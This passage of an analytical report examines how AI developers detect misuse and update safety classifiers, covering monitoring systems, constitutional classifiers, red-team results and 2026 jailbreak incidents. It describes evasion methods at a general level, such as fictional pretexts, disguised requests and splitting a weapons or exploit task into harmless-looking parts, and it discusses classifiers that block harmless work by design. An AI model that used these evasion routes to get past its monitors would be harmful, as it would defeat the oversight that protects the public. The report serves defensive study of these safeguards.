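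Analysts can colour the groups by classifier score and look for mismatches. Low scores on a group that describes obvious abuse suggest that the classifier is missing misuse, while high scores on harmless work suggest false positives. Anthropic has used Clio to look for both. The company also found and banned a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which looked like misuse only when analysts saw the accounts together.

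Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. Models leave out private details when they write the summaries, and a further check removes any group whose summary still contains them. The system also discards any group that comes from only one or a few accounts. That is sensible for privacy, but a lone attacker with an unusual method could disappear from the results. The published analysis also left out business customers, including everyone using the API.

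The other system examines one user at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic built it when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A model summarises each exchange in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries and reports on the user's overall behaviour, citing exchanges for a human to check. One request to click a button could be part of testing a website, but thousands might reveal a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

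Human reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to use in deciding whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't specifically listed such attempts. Sumers and colleagues say that this monitoring helps Anthropic decide where it needs new classifiers, but they don't name a classifier that resulted from it.

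### How long the evidence lasts

Both systems need stored conversations, which the companies keep for different lengths of time. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (consumer accounts) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (business customers), and on OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Type of account | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
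| Anthropic, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, API | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

Anthropic can keep the classifier scores for flagged conversations for up to seven years, much longer than it usually keeps the text. The check on the 832 accounts needs the text, because it involves rescoring the original conversations. The oldest conversations will start to reach the usual limit in March 2027, although Anthropic can keep data longer when it needs to enforce its rules.

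Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't look for patterns across past requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, even for customers with these agreements.

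Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related conversations that stay in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says its staff receive only an alert's category and severity, not the conversation.

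In September Anthropic announced a similar plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud storage, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that some customers can use the Fable models without data retention until the new system is ready.

These arrangements protect confidential work and can still stop an attack, but they make it harder to improve a safeguard afterwards. An engineer can't learn from an alert marked "cyber, severe" which pretext fooled the model. The customer would have to investigate and choose to share what it found. The loss may be small if large businesses rarely attack anyone, but Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep and review flagged conversations from particular customers, after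 notifying them in writing, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### Permission to train on flagged conversations

A company may be allowed to store a conversation but not to train on it. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to let it train on users' chats unless they opt out. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company may still process flagged conversations from people who have opted out.

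Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company may use flagged chats to improve its detection and enforcement, including by training models for its safeguards team. That clearly covers classifiers, but it is less clear whether it covers training Claude itself to refuse. ConductAtlas, which archives company policies, reads the July 2026 privacy policy more broadly and says that the opt-out from model training doesn't apply to flagged chats. Neither reading shows that Anthropic has trained anything on flagged chats.

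The rules for business customers are stricter. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on their conversations by default. It lists exceptions for customers who send feedback or agree to share their data, but not for flagged conversations. OpenAI has had a similar rule for its API since March 2023, with an exception for customers who opt in.

An attacker who uses the API may therefore leave a detailed record that investigators can study but engineers can't use for training by default. Engineers can still write new examples of the attacker's method without reusing the conversation. Anthropic already trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules, so a good description of the attack might be enough to update them.

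## Experiments on updating classifiers from observed attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic turns written rules into a classifier. Other researchers have tested how much a classifier can learn from ordinary traffic or from a few real attacks. The results are mostly encouraging, but nearly all of these experiments start after someone has found the attack.

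### From written rules to a working filter

The engineers start with a constitution, which here means lists of harmful and harmless topics in plain English. In their chemical weapons example, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry. It also includes phishing, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

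A language model then writes questions and answers on the topics in both lists. The team uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write the harmful half. The helpful-only model still refuses occasionally, so another model removes its refusals, which would otherwise be included in the data as examples of harm.

Software then augments the examples by rewriting them in other languages, in different words or in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each rewrite keeps the original label because the meaning stays the same. For some classifiers, the team also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asks it to invent new ones. The team left these invented jailbreaks out of the chemical weapons classifier because the examples meant to be harmless were too similar to the harmful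 ones, which interfered with training.

The engineers train one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. The answer classifier produces a new score after every token, so that it can stop an answer halfway through. This makes training awkward, because each label describes a whole answer. An answer might open with a harmless paragraph on laboratory safety and turn dangerous only at the end. Sharma and colleagues train on a blend of two scores:

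score used in training = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

In use, the highest score so far is the one that matters, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. But training on that score alone can be unstable, so ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Finally, the engineers tried many combinations of blocking thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

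The finished system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, including attempts that used types of rewriting the engineers had kept out of training. The same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They made more errors on specialist questions, wrongly flagging 26% of a very hard chemistry set.

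### Where a misuse case could enter

Engineers could use the attempt by the scammer who said the phishing emails were for a novel to improve a scam classifier built this way. If the classifier's constitution didn't mention fake charities, they could add a rule and generate examples from it. If the rule existed but the classifier missed the request because of the fictional pretext, they could add "present the request as part of a story" to the list of rewrites, and include harmless requests from real novelists. They could also lower the score at which the classifier blocks requests, which needs no retraining but would block more requests from honest fundraisers.

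The new rewrite could be useful well beyond phishing. A fake charity appeal would not itself help train a chemical weapons classifier, but the classifier might learn to recognize the same pretext.

Retraining isn't always the right fix. In an early test of Anthropic's classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Retraining the classifier on that attack would have left the error in place.

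Sharma and colleagues don't report using misuse cases in any of these ways. Their harmful training examples are synthetic, and their ordinary harmless examples came from contractors rather than users. They used Claude.ai conversations to measure refusals and compute use. They did adapt the classifiers when they noticed weaknesses during development, and they recommend updating the constitution regularly as developers learn more from testing. They withheld some details for security, so Anthropic's actual training method may include steps the paper leaves out.

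The published method also uses false positives to update the classifier. In early experiments, the team found topics that a classifier wrongly refused, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier. Adding examples from the harmless list also improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can block more suspicious requests without exceeding its limit on false positives.

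### What red-teamers changed

Anthropic's best-documented classifier update followed red-team attacks. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It cost 50% more to run, so they built two cheaper systems.

The first of these is a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one. The final system uses a probe for the first check and passes on about 5.5%. For that traffic, it combines the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the larger classifier's (weighted 0.45).

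The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as useful if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Running cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
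| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cost fell by a very large amount, but the evidence that security improved is weaker. If the old system and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time, given how many queries each received. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a result that good slightly less than one time in twenty. The redesign probably helped, but the team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds, and the systems guarded different models, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the redesign's effect.

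Participants in the bounty programme spent over 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found no fully detailed universal jailbreak in the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system is therefore less reassuring, because a bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that a more determined team finds.

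A successful attack can still make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising requests and answers on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. They worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial on live traffic before the system takes over. Some of the flagged requests may have been real misuse, so the false positive rate could be lower. The figure also doesn't count misuse the system missed.

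Cunningham and colleagues also trained the newer classifiers on synthetic data, and probably on some red-team attacks. One of their tests used only attacks from people "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which implies that they had trained on other people's attacks. They suggest that data more representative of production traffic could produce better classifiers.

### OpenAI's early loop from user traffic

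*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already described how OpenAI used its users' traffic to train a moderation classifier to recognise sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. People can often judge such content from a single message, which makes it easier to label than fraud or espionage.

The main difficulty was that the worst content is rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Labelling 10,000 random prompts would therefore yield only about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats.

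OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The team took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every item. It then selected some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain. After people labelled the selection, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

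To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 items of real traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random. The classifier also improved more in every category than one trained on random selections.

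Another of their experiments shows how much real traffic helped. The score below, which the team measured on production traffic, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds rare cases without raising many false alarms.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 |

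Synthetic examples helped the classifier detect hate a little and self-harm hardly at all, while production examples helped greatly with both. This is evidence against relying on synthetic data, but it isn't decisive. The language models of 2022 produced much worse text than those that generate training data now, and the team had designed many of the synthetic examples to correct a bias about demographic groups rather than to cover self-harm.

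This is a feedback loop with a measured effect, but it used all kinds of undesired content rather than content from particular people whom OpenAI had investigated and banned. OpenAI published the work seven months before its March 2023 rule against training on API customers' data by default. That rule probably reduced the traffic such a loop can use.

### Learning from one successful attack

Labelling thousands of messages takes time, and a company that has just discovered a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that is enough. It examined how well a company could recover after a few attacks had succeeded, rather than trying to build a defence that never fails.

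The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies, such as disguising a request in code or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. They gave the defence a few successful attacks from each. A language model then summarised how each attack worked and wrote similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers call this step "proliferation". They used the new examples, along with harmless ones, to update the defence in five ways.

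| Method | What the researchers update | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the guard | Retrain a classifier that reads each prompt | Best on both the same and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Train a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
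| Examples in the guard's prompt | Show the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on altered attacks than text patterns did |
| Defensive suffix | Add protective text to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from extra examples |

With one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three target models. At those rates, about one in 250 of the original attacks that used to work would still succeed, as would about one in 16 of the altered ones.

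Most of the improvement came from proliferation, or training on generated variants of the observed attack. When the researchers only repeated the one observed attack during training, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both test sets. With the largest number of generated attacks, that fell to 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though not consistently.

These results are impressive given so little evidence, but the test was easier than defending against real attackers would be. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody tried to find a way around the updated defence. They warn that attackers who knew how the response system worked might design attacks to exploit it. The rise in refusals was small, but it may be larger on other data, because the harmless prompts used for both training and testing came from WildChat.

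### Keeping up with new attacks

Later studies have tested this idea over longer periods. Without updates, a classifier can be poor at detecting attack methods that are new to it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one widely used open model caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the attacks in three unfamiliar groups.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracked the decline in detection month by month, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

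Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label all the earlier data every week.

Updating the detector worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Many came from a website where users voted for their favourites, and Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate how each jailbreak spread. People who share popular prompts may be easier to keep up with than someone who builds a private attack. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.

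The strongest evidence from a deployed product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. It sells a guardrail, a small classifier that checks traffic to and from other companies' AI models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guardrail learns from its failures. Some of the authors work for Sangfor, which has an interest in good results, but the team has released its test sets.

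An update starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail fails to catch a type of attack or harmful content. They write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Automated checks remove bad ones, and the system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or that is difficult for it, along with some of the easy ones. The system then trains a fresh model on the data from this and all earlier updates. The new model can go live if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any old one.

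Including easy examples in the training data improved the updated guardrail. In the update for requests for help with gambling, the old guardrail caught 43% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Training on only the difficult examples produced a guardrail that caught 90% and wrongly flagged 9%. When some easy examples were included, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. A company that trained only on the attacks it had missed could therefore end up with a noticeably worse classifier than one that also included cases it already handled well.

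Sangfor needed updates for 15 threats between April and June 2026, and the system completed 14. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language. Staff then took over.

Ming and colleagues complete most of the first four steps of a documented feedback claim. They describe each threat, show whether the old guardrail was too strict or too lenient, explain the retraining and measure its effect on real traffic. They don't describe the individual cases behind the threats. Staff also gather examples from red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. One update targeted misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which shows that this kind of system can be trained to block whatever its owner or customers consider harmful.

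### How fast is fast enough?

A Sangfor update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours with the old manual process. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly an attacker can do damage.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to answer this with a model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen limit. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose AI could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours and allows itself one month to reduce a risk that is on course to exceed the limit.

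The yearly risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage from a successful attempt and by the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce it by making every attempt slower:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of dangerous requests a person has completed, *Q* is how many they make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the extra time they spend getting past the safeguards. The function *p* gives their chance of success after a given time.

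Suppose someone needs answers to 200 requests and can make 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, they don't reach the same chance of success until day 80, and anyone who gives up earlier never reaches it.

Clymer and colleagues then simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The extra time disappears, but risk doesn't jump at once, because people still need weeks or months to finish what they are attempting. In the example, risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough.

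The three-month figure comes from example settings, and the researchers stress that the inputs to such a model are highly uncertain. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if the method spreads on social media. A rush of new attempts would leave the developer less time.

The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, so they include the time the developer takes to notice it. A developer that took ten weeks to notice would have only about three weeks left, less than the month it had planned for. Sangfor's 16 hours start when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed it. They don't appear to include the final release review either.

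Anthropic estimates that many classifier adjustments take one to ten days, which is well within the imaginary developer's month. Repairing a design flaw might take more than a month, and the developer could restrict access to the model while it worked on a fix.

If one dangerous answer is enough to cause a disaster, blocking later ones is little help, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate in such cases. Rapid response is much better suited to phishing. Each email can hurt someone straight away, but a scammer usually needs to send many, so a classifier updated within days could still prevent most of the harm.

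### Attacks that nobody notices or labels correctly

Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. In their experiment, they use another language model to label each attack as successful or not, and they treat those labels as correct. A company working with real traffic has to find the attacks itself, and it will sometimes get the labels wrong.

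OpenAI's active learning was good at finding content that the classifier already scored as suspicious or uncertain. An attack that the classifier confidently scored as harmless could reach a human only through the random part of the sample. If such an attack made up one in 100,000 prompts, people labelling 2,000 random prompts per round would see it on average once in 50 rounds.

Retraining a detector on its own predictions could make this worse. When Piet and colleagues' detector misses an attack, that attack is labelled harmless in the next week's training data. They acknowledge that the method fails against completely new attacks, so they built a separate search to find them. It takes the suspected jailbreak out of a prompt, attaches it to known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with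 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new ones the detector had missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the classifier automatically.

Sangfor also looks for unfamiliar harm in conversations that differ from everything in the guardrail's training data. Staff review a group of similar conversations only once it contains at least 30, so they might never see those of one careful attacker. Ming and colleagues keep a human decision at this step partly because an attacker could otherwise corrupt the system's training by feeding it misleading examples.

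Checking labels is easier than finding attacks, but it can also miss errors. Markov and colleagues split their training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the other half's labels. They flagged examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of a sample of flagged examples had wrong labels, people relabelled all the flagged examples. This should catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that most labellers share, because both models would learn it.

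Labeling each message correctly can still miss an attack that someone has split into ordinary tasks. The studies by Piet and Ming cover only single requests or single exchanges, and only one of the six strategies in *Rapid Response* was built around a longer conversation. The results of all three studies may therefore not apply to the split-up attacks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports.

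## Deployed classifiers before and after a change

Four changes to deployed classifiers in 2026 are described in enough detail to apply the five-step test, which runs from the observed misuse to any change in the risk assessment. Anthropic made three of them and xAI made one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use, but it has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Its cyber safeguards pair a probe with a larger classifier, as did the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. When these safeguards block a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

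Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes testing before launch. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8. It had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind after a block. A public bounty programme on a similar set of safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to one of the simpler tasks.

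The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. When Anthropic released the model, they were still testing and could not yet get it through a long attack reliably.

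Anthropic therefore knew at launch that experts could partly bypass the cyber safeguards. It expected the classifiers to withstand top red-teamers for several days, and planned to update the classifiers quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report on how they bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

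Anthropic then tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit in the report. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker very little that wasn't already available elsewhere. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier to block it. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

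The case does fairly well on the five-step test, except that nobody is known to have misused the model. Anthropic describes what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, but not how their prompts got past the classifier, so outsiders have only part of the diagnosis. The change is specific and its effect is quantified, but the block rate of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, updated defences did worse on altered versions of an attack than on the original, and the same could be true here. Anthropic also doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. On the last step, Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no cyber ability unique to Mythos-class models.

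The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is outside support for the safeguards, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. It also can't show that the update helped, because the reported assessment is the same for the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past.

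### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's main explanation for the bypass is that it reached only the "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless.

A company might want a classifier to block some requests that are less risky than the ones it is really worried about, so that it still catches dangerous requests in disguise. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier scores each request for risk from 0 to 100, and the company is really worried about requests above 70. Someone finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 25 points. If the classifier blocks at 70, a request for ransomware that would normally score 90 now scores 65 and gets through. If it blocks at 40, it still stops the ransomware request, though the disguise would get a routine search for bugs through by lowering its score from 50 to 25.

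With the lower cut-off, many jailbreaks unlock only things that Anthropic wasn't very worried about, but the classifier also blocks every honest programmer whose request scores 50. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but they affected security professionals much more. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who found that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it was loosely related to hacking. Another specialist found that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger a block.

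Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor. That seems reasonable for most of what Amazon found, but the exploit is harder to classify. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It counts finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk dual use, and blocks a large share of these requests only as a safety margin. It counts developing exploits as high-risk dual use, and intends to block all such requests on Fable 5.

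The classifier therefore let through a type of task it should have stopped, but the lapse gave attackers little advantage because every other model tested could write the same exploit. The UK institute's early jailbreak also produced answers about exploitation, so its severity is similarly hard to judge.

According to the post, phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, but fraud and scams without malware are outside the cyber classifiers' scope. Separate classifiers cover some of the out-of-scope topics. The cyber classifiers would probably not cover the forty fake charity emails in the hypothetical phishing case.

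### A scale for jailbreaks

In the same post, Anthropic proposes the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates how serious a jailbreak is on four axes. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and calls the published version an early draft.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Other available tools or models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
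| Breadth: how many tasks or targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

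The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the weakness will take a long time to fix. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

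The Amazon technique would probably get that zero, based on Anthropic's own findings. The incident that took two models offline for nearly three weeks would then rank as informational. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, but the reasoning is sound, because a jailbreak matters less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere without one.

The drawback is that the score depends on what other tools can do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, because in the example no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner can now detect the flaw. SC Media reports that Anthropic expects other companies to release Mythos-class models, possibly with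 fewer protections, within six to twelve months. If they do, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0 without any improvement in its classifiers. The scale could still help companies decide what to fix first, but a falling score would be poor evidence that a safeguard had improved.

The four axes don't depend on who found the jailbreak, so Anthropic could score one from a banned account in the same way. But the reporting channels it describes are built for researchers, who can submit jailbreaks through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock.

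### "Violative cyber exchanges"

The Amazon episode began with researchers, but observed misuse could have shaped Fable 5's classifiers before launch. SC Media reported that Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on "violative cyber exchanges", which could easily mean conversations from banned accounts.

In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic writes that it "sourced a dataset of violative cyber exchanges" and then altered the data to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It also added attacks generated by its automated red-teamers and gave more weight to long tasks in which a model acts by itself, since these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic doesn't say where the original exchanges came from.

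The "violative" exchanges could be real conversations that broke the rules, as the word suggests. Anthropic's consumer terms would allow the company to use those. But paid contractors could also have written the exchanges, or a model could have generated them. Anthropic says the approach follows its constitutional classifiers, whose published training method relies mainly on synthetic data, so it is a little more likely that a model generated them.

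Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, repeats the sentence almost word for word. For a test described elsewhere in the card, Anthropic sampled vulnerability-finding requests from traffic its monitoring probes had picked up, along with general cyber-related conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model grade them. Anthropic therefore discloses that it uses customers' traffic to evaluate a classifier, but it does not say where the training data comes from.

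Any real conversations in the original training set would have come mostly from older models, because Fable 5 had no public users before June. At launch, Anthropic said it would keep business data from Fable 5 for 30 days, and promised not to train new Claude models on it or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It also said the data would help it identify and reduce false positives, which seems to allow training classifiers. But Anthropic doesn't list training among the uses on its help page about the policy, which covers looking for misuse across many requests and having staff review flagged content.

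Even if all the exchanges came from banned accounts, the claim would be hard to use as evidence of feedback, because readers would not know which cases went into the classifier or whether it would have been worse without them.

### When the feedback loosens a classifier

The biology classifier, by contrast, changed because it was blocking too much. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of questions that the classifier sent to a weaker model at launch as "sometimes comically" broad.

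Anthropic had planned from the start to narrow the block. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined one classifier. After launch, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments before retraining the classifier. On 7 August Anthropic announced that the retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

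The update mainly helps students, some clinicians, and people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet do much of their work on Fable 5.

The 85% figure measures convenience much better than safety. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests in a week, ten of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150, an 85% drop. The update is a clear improvement if all ten are still blocked, but it may be a serious mistake if five now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't say what share of such requests either version catches.

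Misuse may have influenced the original, broader block. Anthropic banned several accounts over dual-use biology in May, and its launch post mentioned concern about well-resourced malicious actors seeking help with high-risk biological research. But Anthropic named no case in the post and also pointed to the model's growing scientific ability, which would have justified caution by itself.

The cyber classifiers soon became less strict as well. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. The new safeguards also produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, before the stricter July classifier, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

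Anthropic's tests suggest that the change reduced security only slightly. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into harmless-looking parts and using a weaker model for the critical steps. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the same weakness in their threat reports, and Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests.

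Another testing firm, Gray Swan, got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code files and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permits both. This sounds similar to what Amazon's researchers had done less than three months earlier, although Anthropic hasn't described the Amazon researchers' prompts in enough detail to be sure. If the two are similar, part of the June fix was a temporary restriction that Anthropic lifted once it had a more precise classifier and a clearer policy.

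### Six weapons investigations

Anthropic's new weapons classifiers have the most direct stated link to banned accounts. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes six investigations into conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It says it used its findings to improve its safeguards and recently launched classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development.

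The most alarming case involved a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of over 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic variant. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote guidance and control code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's work. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

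Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The users hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole project. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation tools that could run offline without Claude.

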